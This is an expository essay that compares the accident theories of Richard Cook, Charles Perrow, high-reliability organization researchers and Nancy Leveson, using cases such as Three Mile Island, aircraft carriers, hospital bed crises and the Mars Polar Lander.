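# Richard Cook, Charles Perrow, high-reliability research and Nancy Leveson on why complex systems fail

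## Four accounts of why complex systems fail

Accident research is the study of how hazardous systems such as nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals fail, and what keeps them from failing more often. Four accounts have strongly influenced it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal accidents* (1984), proposed a general theory that accidents are inevitable in some technologies. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), reported field studies of organizations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents. Richard Cook, a physician, summarized what he had learned from medicine and other risky trades in a treatise of a few pages in 1998. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an engineering method in 2004. The four accounts differ on whether accidents are inevitable, how much safety depends on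 the people who run a system, and how much designers can do.

### Cook's eighteen points

Cook (1953–2022) began his career as a software engineer and became an anesthesiologist. From 1988 he and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how experts cope with risk and with clumsy machines. They published *Behind Human Error* with other colleagues in 1994. In 2004 Cook attended the first meeting on resilience engineering, the study of a system's ability to adjust and keep working when demands exceed what anyone planned for. His colleagues give a fuller account of his career in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022).

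In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook makes 18 numbered points in four pages. They are the claims of an experienced observer, and he offers no evidence for them apart from a footnote on how societies settle on causes.

The first six points describe the systems themselves. Cook holds that transport, healthcare and power generation are hazardous by nature. Because the consequences of failure are so severe, people add defences over the years, such as backup equipment, training, procedures and certification. These defences usually work. A catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. These systems therefore always contain latent failures, flaws that do no harm until they combine with others. Nobody can remove them all, partly because of the cost and partly because it is hard to see beforehand how a given flaw might matter. The flaws also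 change as technology and work practices change. So a complex system runs as a broken system, kept going by its backups and by people who work around the flaws, and catastrophe is always possible.

Cook's claim that one failure is never enough to cause an accident is about heavily defended systems. In a 2010 review of accident theories, researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF discuss a train collision at Åsta, where one error may have sufficed. The single-track line had no automatic train control, and the traffic controllers had no effective way to reach the crew. The collision therefore limits Cook's claim more than it refutes it.

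Points 7, 8 and 15 concern what people do after an accident. If an accident took several failures together, no single one was the "root cause", and Cook attributes the search for one to a social need to blame something specific. Hindsight also misleads investigators, because once they know the outcome, the warning signs look much plainer than they did to the people on the spot.

If each failure was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, which is a reason to pick one and fix it. Cook replies in point 15 that the same accident was already very unlikely to happen again, because the mix of latent failures keeps changing, and that the fix usually adds complexity in which new failures can go unnoticed. This seems right for rare combinations of failures, but it is less persuasive for flaws that recur. Three of the four failures in the Three Mile Island accident, Perrow's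 central case, had happened before.

The largest group of points (9 to 13, 17 and 18) is about practitioners, the people at the "sharp end" who handle the hazardous process directly. Managers, designers and regulators, who shape that work from a distance, are at the "blunt end". Practitioners have to both produce and prevent accidents. Outsiders tend to notice the first job in quiet times and the second after a disaster. All practitioners' actions are gambles, including the ones that turn out well, because practitioners act without knowing the outcome. Organizations are often vague, sometimes on purpose, about how much risk they will accept for how much output, so someone at the sharp end has to decide. An anesthetist, for example, decides by beginning or refusing to begin an operation with too few staff.

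Practitioners also adapt the system as they work. They shield vulnerable parts, move resources to where they expect trouble, keep a way to retreat and watch for early signs that they should cut back production. Usually they choose a familiar routine, but occasionally they have to invent one. In Cook's view, people create safety from moment to moment through these adaptations. To do so they need expertise, which an organization must divide between its hardest work and training successors. They also need experience of failure, without which they cannot tell where performance begins to deteriorate. Operators of a system that almost never comes near failure therefore have little chance to learn where that point is.

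In point 14, Cook warns that when accidents are rare, managers are tempted to bring in new technology to remove small, frequent failures, and that this technology may create rare but much larger ones. He had seen new equipment fail in a new way in 1992. According to his colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs, a computerized infusion device in an operating room was delivering medication while it appeared to be off, and only quick action by the anesthesia team kept the drug out of the patient. Over the next 48 hours, Cook built an apparatus to find out what the device was actually doing, and this revealed many design problems.

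The remaining point, 16, is that safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to the system as a whole. A hospital cannot buy safety or assign it to a department, and it cannot count on staying safe, because the system keeps changing.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow began from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which he summarizes in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. Four things failed, including a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled each failure separately, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

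To explain why such things happen, Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that people cannot see or quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more of it than an assembly line. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others because there is little slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled, but when it fails people can understand why. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but its coupling is loose enough that another dean can step in if one is absent. Nuclear plants have both properties, and according to Normal Accident Theory, systems with both will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they may be very rare.

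Perrow defines system accidents as those that arise from the unexpected interaction of several failures. He contrasts them with component failure accidents, in which something breaks or someone makes a mistake and the damage follows a path that people could have expected. Component failure accidents are far more common and, he thinks, preventable. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill from his theory because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. But Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl among the disasters that met Perrow's criteria, so the distinction is evidently hard to apply.

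### Field studies of high-reliability organizations

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied high-reliability organizations (HROs), which do hazardous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. They picked three cases that seemed to do this under the conditions Perrow thought most dangerous: the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

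The carriers were the most surprising case. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so, and probably nobody in the Navy knows every task on board. Yet by April 1987 the USS Enterprise had taken 250,000 arrested landings, in which a cable catches the incoming aircraft. Those landings required about a million separate settings of the machinery, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues credit constant retraining, continual talk in which many people listen for anything out of place, and authority that shifts with the task. Even the most junior sailor on the deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing danger, and is not punished if the alarm is false.

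Two management scholars, Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, later turned findings of this kind into five principles that they recommend to organizations in general:

- Preoccupation with failure: encourage people to report errors, and treat small lapses as possible signs of a wider weakness.
- Reluctance to simplify: look for evidence against the first explanation, and do not force an odd event into a familiar category.
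- Sensitivity to operations: keep close watch on the work as people actually do it, minute by minute.
- Commitment to resilience: build spare skills and knowledge, so that people can correct errors before they grow.
- Deference to expertise: in trouble, let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever that person's rank.

In a later book with the same title, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) apply the principles to Washington Mutual, an American bank that collapsed in 2008. In 2003 its compliance department checked 270 loans from its high-risk lending arm and judged 40 percent of them unacceptable, but the bank continued its risky lending. The example illustrates the first principle vividly, but Weick and Sutcliffe picked out the warning signs after the outcome was known, which Cook warns investigators about.

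The original field studies have a similar weakness because the researchers chose their cases for success. Without comparable organizations that had the same habits and still had accidents, it is hard to tell which habits mattered. Perrow makes the reverse complaint about accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find at a wrecked plant and never visit the plants where the same conditions did no harm. The field studies were also narrow in scope. According to a chapter in *Organizing for Reliability*, the researchers looked at subunits such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole ship, let alone the Navy.

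### Leveson's engineering method

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), is most interested in accidents where nothing broke. One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have helped.

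Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that something or someone must enforce to prevent a loss. For the reactor, one constraint might be that catalyst must never be present without enough cooling water. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether the cause is a broken part, an outside disturbance or an interaction between parts that were all working. The controls include management and regulation as well as valves and software. An investigator using STAMP asks which constraints the system violated and why the controls failed to enforce them. A designer can ask the same questions before anything goes wrong.

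Leveson borrows Perrow's term "system accident" for cases like the reactor, but she doesn't require any failure, whereas Perrow requires several that interact. The difference is partly one of wording, since Perrow also counts a faulty design as a failure. It still matters in practice, because a spare computer with the same instructions would have made the same mistake.

### Common ground

Cook and Leveson have similar views of safety, although Cook wrote a treatise as a doctor and Leveson developed an engineering method. Both call safety an emergent property. Leveson uses the example of a valve, whose reliability an engineer can judge by examining it alone, but whose safety depends on the plant around it.

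Cook and Leveson also both reject the idea of a single root cause. Cook argues that an accident needs several contributors. Leveson argues that an investigator can always trace events one step further back, so the stopping point is arbitrary, and people who want to assign blame tend to stop at someone they can blame. Her example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for that one keystroke that all fit the events, from the crew's haste to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

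Some of this agreement comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He argued that people doing normal work, under steady pressure to produce more for less, gradually move an organization toward the boundary of safe operation. Eventually some ordinary variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident, and if that trigger had been missing, another would have set it off. Leveson quotes this argument, and she built STAMP partly on a model by Rasmussen and his colleague Svedung that runs from government down to the workplace. Cook wrote *Going solid* (2005) with Rasmussen, and the paper uses Rasmussen's model to describe what happens when hospitals lose their slack.

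Woods, who by 2011 had collaborated with Cook for more than twenty years, is a second link. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues wanted to add a third view, a systems approach from engineering, to the debate between Perrow and the HRO researchers. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson named Rasmussen, Leveson and Woods as advocates of such an approach.

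## Are accidents inevitable?

People who call accidents inevitable may mean any of three things. The most modest is Cook's point 6, that nobody can remove the potential for catastrophe from a complex system, which leaves open whether a catastrophe ever happens. Perrow goes further and says that accidents will happen in systems both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Perrow (2011) repeated this view after the disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that normal accidents "will inevitably occur" in such systems despite the best efforts to prevent them. The third meaning adds a conclusion about policy. Perrow ends his book by telling readers to abandon some technologies, redesign others whatever the short-run cost, and regulate others even though regulation is imperfect. Cook's treatise contains no such advice.

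### How soon and how bad

Perrow writes in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that the word "normal" is "not a statement of frequency". His example is death, which is normal for us even though each of us dies only once.

Even if accidents are inevitable eventually, their likelihood over a given period can vary widely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plant has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 3%, and the plant would have to run for almost 700 years before an accident became more likely than not. But if 100 such plants run independently for the same 30 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 95%. An accident can therefore be nearly certain for an industry and unlikely for any one plant. If engineers cut each plant's yearly risk to 0.01%, the industry's chance of an accident over those 30 years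 falls to about 26%. An accident would still be inevitable if the plants ran forever, but most people would consider the industry much safer.

Even in the long run, an accident is certain only if the risk stays above some minimum. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every year, the chance of ever having an accident would stay below 0.2%, although the potential for one would never quite disappear. So Cook's claim can be true even when Perrow's is false. Perrow thinks that risk often falls with experience. He writes that many systems started out complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them found ways to become less so. He allows that nuclear plants may eventually do the same.

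In 1984 Perrow thought that nuclear power's record was too short to judge. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book for a course at Ohio University, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one that failed. At the invented rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of an accident in 35 reactor-years is only about 3%, so a clean record over that period would have been very weak evidence of safety.

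Perrow also uses "accident" more broadly than most people do, to mean any event that damages a subsystem or the whole system, whether or not it hurts anyone. He estimated that about 10% of the roughly 3,000 events that American nuclear plants reported each year were accidents, and that perhaps 5 or 10% of those were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, very few of which came near a catastrophe.

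An accident needs further bad luck to become a catastrophe. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly were missing. Perrow suspects this is one reason elites keep building risky systems. It also means someone can accept his theory and still doubt that a catastrophe is likely within any period that matters to them.

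### Perrow's argument

Perrow assumes that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail, so in a large system several things are likely to be wrong at once.

He then argues that failures can combine by routes that nobody designed. In one of his examples, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a submerged wreck on its way up the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and shut it again. They believed that the oil was giving off explosive gas, but three small gas tanks, stored there as empties, had burst in the heat. Such interactions are a small minority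 even in complex systems. *Book Review* suggests that perhaps 90% of interactions are straightforward in the systems most prone to system accidents, compared with 99% elsewhere.

Tight coupling then leaves people too little time to work out what is wrong. Steps cannot be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, so people depend mostly on the means of recovery that designers built in. At Three Mile Island, all four failures happened within thirteen seconds.

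Perrow's last premise is that adding protection makes a system more complex and so creates new ways to fail. He relies on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied failures that disable several parts at once. Perrow takes from Hagen that extra components, which had been the main defence against such failures, had also been their main source. His other examples include a Ranger moon probe, on which a short circuit in a safety device had drained the power supply by the time the probe reached the moon. Without this premise, Perrow's argument would fail, because engineers could keep adding protection until the risk was negligible.

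Cook's point 15 is narrower because it covers only the fixes organizations make after an accident. He also credits backups with helping to keep flawed systems running, so in his view a new defence has drawbacks but may still be worth having. Perrow needs a stronger claim, that added protection always creates enough new trouble to keep the risk well above zero.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson agrees with Perrow about redundancy but rejects his conclusion. She, Dulac and their colleagues object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or decouple parts so that trouble in one does not reach the others. They can shape connectors so that a technician cannot easily join the wrong wires. Some measures, such as lifeboats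 on a ship, work even if nobody predicted what would cause the accident. Many of these measures add no complexity, and some reduce it.

Dulac and colleagues cite the 1966 partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an accident caused by a safety device. An advisory committee on reactor safety had insisted on adding zirconium sheet metal, which did not appear on the blueprints. The metal was not fastened firmly enough, so the liquid sodium coolant tore a piece loose, and the piece blocked the coolant's flow to part of the core. The metal was an extra safety feature and did not duplicate anything, so the case is better evidence about safety devices in general than about redundancy. It is also poor evidence that accidents are inevitable, because Perrow classed it as a component failure accident, the preventable kind, and firmer fastenings would probably have prevented it.

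In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow recommends redesigning some dangerous systems to make them simpler and more loosely coupled, so the charge that he considers only redundancy is not quite fair. He points out, for example, that there is no engineering need to put spent fuel pools on top of nuclear plants. Dulac and colleagues partly concede the point when they say that Perrow gives designers a clue by identifying the two properties they should reduce.

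Perrow and Leveson disagree mainly about how much of a system's danger designers can change. Perrow says accidents are inevitable "given the system characteristics". Leveson and her colleagues reply that engineers usually choose those characteristics. Engineers can't change the physics of a nuclear reaction, but they can build many different plants around it. Leveson and her colleagues suspect that Perrow generalized from the American nuclear industry, which had long used one basic design for political reasons.

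Physics limits what a designer can do. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat for days, on much the same timetable in every power reactor, and something has to carry that heat away. Perrow and Leveson agree that safer designs are often possible within such limits but tend to be less efficient. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. For many systems, then, whether accidents are inevitable depends partly on how much efficiency people will give up to avoid them.

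Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's classification of industries with their accident records. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the complex, tightly coupled group, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. He described mining as fairly loosely coupled, but it has always been dangerous. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues cite chemical plants as accident-prone manufacturing that should be safe according to the theory, but Perrow put chemical plants in the same group as nuclear plants. His theory is also about system accidents, and he said none of the mining accidents he described was one.

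But this defence makes the theory harder to test. If overall accident rates can't be used to judge it, researchers have to measure complexity and coupling separately from the accidents they are supposed to explain. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged both properties partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had system accidents. He later welcomed a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both in the petroleum industry and, he says, supported his theory.

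### Do high-reliability organizations refute Perrow?

The good record of HROs does not by itself refute Perrow, because he expects system accidents to be rare. Leveson and colleagues also deny that HROs are the kind of organization he meant. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Carrier crews in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft. Perrow had classed airways and power grids as systems with mostly straightforward interactions, so two of the three original HRO cases were never in his most dangerous group.

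La Porte and Consolini, who study high-reliability organizations (HROs), wrote in 1991 that these organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac and colleagues treat this as an admission. They argue that a system whose interactions people understand that well is not interactively complex, so its safety supports Perrow's theory. But Dulac and colleagues overstate the point when they speak of perfect knowledge. In the same passage, La Porte and Consolini say that people in HROs fear being "lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency".

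In *Organizing for Reliability*, HRO researchers stress a culture that keeps everyone alert to what they may be missing, and say that mechanical control, redundancy and impressive technology do not fully explain this success. This is a good answer to the complaint that HRO research relies on redundancy, but it is less convincing about coupling, because an alert operator may notice an unexpected interaction and still have no time to stop it.

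Hospitals have since tried to adopt high-reliability practices, so researchers can compare organizations that follow them to different degrees. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 American organizations that treat children. The overall score for high-reliability practice had no significant association with the harm patients suffered in hospital, but a better score for safety culture was associated with less serious harm. This is limited support for the HRO view, since the sample was small, the researchers tested several scores, and hospitals with a good safety culture may differ in other ways.

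The political scientist Scott Sagan carried out the most direct test of the two theories. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and asked which theory explained them better. *High reliability organizations*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes his summary of the HRO researchers' view that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". According to Perrow, Sagan found the HRO theory inadequate and gave two further reasons to expect accidents. People have a limited ability to reason under uncertainty, and groups inside an organization protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective and the organizations often failed to learn from accidents.

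Perrow is hardly neutral, and Leveson and colleagues think Sagan's near misses could equally show how well defended the system was. A false alarm that Perrow describes in *Normal Accidents* can be read both ways. NORAD, the North American air defence command, continually sent its command posts a test message to confirm that the line was open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and changed the zero to a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. Satellites and radar showed no missiles, so NORAD knew within three minutes that the alarm was false. Perrow would stress that a safety check caused the alarm, while a high-reliability researcher would stress that independent sensors exposed it. More near misses would not settle the disagreement, because every near miss includes both a failure and a recovery.

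### How a hospital becomes tightly coupled

Perrow's chart gives each kind of system a fixed position. Cook and Rasmussen cite him on tight coupling as a source of accidents, but they describe it as a condition a hospital can enter and leave. They call entering it "going solid", nuclear power slang for when a boiler fills completely with water and suddenly becomes hard to control.

Hospital units are usually loosely coupled. If intensive care is full, the emergency room or the recovery room can hold a patient for a while. Cook and Rasmussen describe what happened at a large American hospital when every unit was full. Patient A's operation was nearly over, but the recovery room had no space. Patient B was in one of the recovery places and should have gone straight to intensive care, but patient C was in the intensive care bed. Patient C was well enough for an ordinary ward, but patient D was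 in the ward bed, ready to leave and waiting for a relative to take him home. Patient A therefore couldn't leave the operating room until patient D's relative arrived. The hospital stayed "solid", with every unit full, for about five weeks, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds.

Cook and Rasmussen explain how a hospital gets into this position with Rasmussen's model of risk. The organization's current state is an "operating point" inside three boundaries. The organization fails economically if it crosses the first, and its staff have too much work if it crosses the second. If it crosses the third, its performance becomes unacceptable and accidents happen. Pressure to save money and effort moves the operating point away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Only accidents show for certain where the third boundary is, so organizations set a margin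 short of it and try to stay inside that margin.

Crossing the margin usually does no immediate harm. After enough harmless crossings, people begin to treat the new position as normal, and the margin moves outward. Cook and Rasmussen call this marginal creep. A painful, publicized accident usually moves the margin back in.

When a hospital goes solid, the operating point begins to move in large jumps. Ordinarily a late discharge has little effect on other units, but when every bed is full it can push the whole hospital past its margin and perhaps into an accident. Staff may make the shortage worse while trying to manage their own work. For example, they may say that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone about to have surgery. Meanwhile the hospital may be making more money, because it is spreading its fixed costs over more patients.

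All this is plausible, but Cook and Rasmussen support it with cases rather than measurements. They say there was little or no work on finding a system's operating point or reducing its movements. Without such measurements, it is hard to tell that an organization is near the boundary until it has an accident.

Perrow also noticed that coupling can change. He describes how the captain of the oil tanker Torrey Canyon took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing high water at his destination would mean waiting five days. Fishing boats delayed his turn, and he had left the steering on automatic, so the helmsman could not turn the wheel when the order came. The ship ran onto rocks and spilled about 100,000 tons of oil. In Perrow's view, production pressure had reduced the slack and moved the voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled group. Cook and Rasmussen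 describe how such pressure can wear down a whole organization's margin over months or years.

Cook and Rasmussen say that high-reliability organizations keep their margins relatively fixed, limit the movements of the operating point, and have staff who share an accurate idea of where that point is. This description fits aircraft carriers in peacetime, which can cancel flights when conditions are bad. A hospital has less freedom to turn away emergencies, and it has a financial reason to stay full.

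The same pressure could undo Leveson's remedies. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system always operates at its capacity, so people soon use any improvement to get more out of it. If decoupling the parts of a hospital creates some slack, managers may later fill it with more patients. Avoiding accidents for a long time would then depend on someone with the authority to keep beds empty even when paying patients could fill them.

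## Operators and design: what keeps a system safe

In 1943 the US military asked a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, why the pilots of certain warplanes kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. Copilots of the C-47, a transport plane whose controls were apart and worked differently, never made the mistake. Woods, Dekker, Cook and two colleagues (2010) tell this story in *Behind Human Error* to show that "human error" is a label people apply afterwards, and that investigators should start from that label instead of stopping there.

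All four accounts look beyond operator error, but for different reasons. Perrow's is partly political. Blaming the design means someone must pay for shutdowns and refits, and blaming managers threatens the people in charge, so investigators can avoid both by blaming operators. Dulac and colleagues give a more technical reason, which is that designers write procedures for an ideal or average plant, but operators run a particular plant that has aged and changed, so they almost never follow the instructions exactly. According to Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, the high-reliability organizations that researchers studied rewarded people who reported errors instead of blaming them.

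Cook's main reasons are hindsight, production pressure and the gamble involved in every action. All three apply to the crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Canada, in March 1989, which Woods and colleagues describe. The pilot took off with slush on the wings, the aircraft barely cleared the trees, and 24 people died. He was experienced and had a reputation for following the rules, so his decision seemed inexplicable. An inquiry that lasted almost two years found more than 30 contributing factors. Company rules required him to shut down the engines before anyone de-iced the wings. Dryden had no equipment for restarting them, and the pilots believed that the aircraft's own starting engine was out of order, so de-icing would have stranded the aircraft and its passengers. He had needed to refuel at Dryden only because managers had refused to let him leave some passengers behind at an earlier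 stop.

The slush looks like an obvious reason not to take off now that we know about the crash, but the pilot was weighing a certain problem against an uncertain one. The decision would have been the same gamble if the aircraft had climbed away, though few people would have remembered it.

This reasoning also excuses managers and designers. The first edition of the book, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), opens with a parable in which "enlightened people" shift the blame for an accident from an operator to the managers and designers. The managers and designers reply that they too had deadlines and did not know what would happen, and the enlightened people have no good answer. Cook's reasons excuse almost everyone about equally, so an organization that accepts them still has to work out what to change.

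### Safety as a control loop

Leveson proposes changing how the system is controlled. In STAMP, a controller is anyone or anything that acts to keep a process within its safety constraints, such as an operator, a piece of software or a regulator. Each controller has a model of the process's current state, how the process's variables should relate to each other and how the process can change. The controller uses this model to choose actions that change the process, and feedback from the process updates the model. Many accidents happen because feedback is missing or wrong, so the model no longer matches the process.

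Dulac and colleagues describe how this happened to the government of Ontario. It closed a public laboratory that tested drinking water, and the private laboratories that took over had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible. The minister of health received no reports of trouble and so believed that the water in the town of Walkerton was better than it was. The contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven.

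Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, applies the same loop before anything goes wrong. Analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control action, which a driver's use of the brakes can illustrate:

- The controller does not take an action that safety requires: the driver fails to brake.
- The controller takes an action that creates a hazard: the driver brakes hard on ice.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order: the driver brakes after the junction.
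- The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long: the driver lets go before the car has stopped.

For each one, analysts then ask what could lead the controller to do it, so they re-examine the model and the feedback.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 fits this scheme closely. As Dulac and colleagues explain it, the landing legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that this signal meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the engines while it was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified. In STAMP's terms, false feedback gave the software a wrong model of the lander's state, so the software took a normal action too early.

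If a failure means a part that breaks, the accident counts against Cook's claim that a catastrophe needs several failures. It fits the claim if oversights also count as failures, and Cook's latent failures can include them. Someone gave the programmers an incomplete description of the signal, the designers did not allow for what the sensors would register as the legs unfolded, and no test before launch led anyone to fix the problem. But investigators who look for long enough can find several oversights behind almost any accident, so on this broad reading it is hard to imagine evidence against the claim.

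The lander also shows a limit to what practitioners can do. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody could step in during the descent. Safety depended entirely on work people had finished beforehand.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Cook and their colleagues are sympathetic to control models like Leveson's, but they ask how "inadequate control" differs from "human error". They answer that analysts must explain why the control was inadequate by tracing the pressures on each level of the organization from the levels above and below. Dulac and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Woods and Cook as an example of the systems approach they favour.

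### Filling the gaps in a design

Cook thinks that every design leaves gaps and that practitioners create safety by adapting to them. Woods and colleagues retell a case that Cook and Connor published in 2004. One Friday night, nurses all over a large hospital found that the wrong drugs had been delivered for their patients. The newly printed medication records matched the deliveries, because the pharmacy's computer had produced both from a corrupted database.

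A senior pharmacist realized that the previous day's paper records, which nurses had updated by hand, were the most reliable information left. There were no copiers near the wards, so staff faxed the records to the pharmacy, and technicians refilled the drug carts from the faxes. Other staff loaded a backup that was more than a day and a half old and re-entered two days of orders. Some doses were late, but as far as managers could tell, no patient received the wrong drug.

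Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that people can rescue a system only if its design allows them to. They need to notice that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to use it, and have a way to intervene. The hospital staff had all of these, but partly by luck. Doctors still wrote their orders by hand, which left a paper trail, and the failure came at the start of a quiet weekend. The pharmacy had already thrown out its typewriters, which would have been useful for labels. If the hospital had finished computerizing its orders, the same skilled staff might have had much less to work from.

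Leveson's example is Fukushima. The operators were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and without power they lost both their instruments and the means to act. Operators sometimes find ways to act that no designer intended. Dekker and colleagues describe how a United Airlines crew lost the use of their aircraft's control surfaces in 1989 and steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. More than half the people on board survived. The crew could improvise this way only because those two engines still worked.

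Leveson wrote *Safety-III* against Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, so applying her arguments to Cook takes some inference. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with "Safety-II", which aims for as many as possible to go right and treats variation in how people work as useful. Leveson finds these terms too vague for engineering, because something has gone right when a chemical plant meets its daily quota, even if the plant is also poisoning its surroundings. She denies that any industry practises Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals, for example, do not wait for infections before they sterilize equipment. She also thinks that people learn little from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators used it led to a patient receiving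 a massive overdose.

Cook would probably agree with Leveson about success, since he thinks practitioners need experience of failure. But a case in her paper suggests that normal work is more informative than she allows. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and this had caused no trouble. But this type of operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her that it required the drug. To understand the omission, investigators had to learn how the work usually went, which is what Hollnagel recommends.

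Leveson writes that engineers keep people in systems to deal with events nobody planned for. She does not want to remove them, and she concedes that designers cannot provide for everything. Cook spent part of his career exposing flaws in medical devices, and he does not deny that better design helps. Their views are mostly compatible, because depending on people to fill gaps in a design is both dangerous and unavoidable.

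Leveson and Cook still differ in emphasis, which could matter when staff keep working around a procedure. Leveson would take the workaround as evidence that the designers had assumed something false, and would look for a better design. Cook would worry more that a redesign might remove something the staff were using to keep patients safe.

### Local authority and shared goals

Dulac and colleagues think some advice from high-reliability research could contribute to accidents. They criticize, for example, local authority, the practice of letting people act on a problem without waiting for their superiors. They point out that a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing but cannot order one, and that the conditions for stopping it are fairly simple.

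They contrast this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. In Rasmussen's analysis, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship, without knowing how their decisions affected one another. Each decision may have been reasonable by itself.

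Zeebrugge is good evidence that organizations need to coordinate local decisions, but weak evidence against the carrier's rule. Many of the decisions Rasmussen analyzed were planning and design choices made long before the ferry sailed. A crew member who saw the open doors and had a carrier sailor's authority to stop the departure might have saved the ship.

Perrow thinks complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, tightly coupled systems need fast responses planned from the centre, and no organization can provide both. Woods and colleagues reply with one of his own cases, in which a frozen water tank cracked on a DC-8 airliner. When the ice thawed, water sprayed onto a valve that controlled the cabin pressure, froze again and made the valve leak. The crew did not know the cause, but they had trained for any loss of pressure, and they brought the aircraft down to breathable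 air in three minutes. A central procedure can therefore work on a failure that nobody understands, provided the same response suits many causes. Woods and colleagues also argue that complexity depends partly on the observer, because an expert may recognize an interaction that would baffle a novice.

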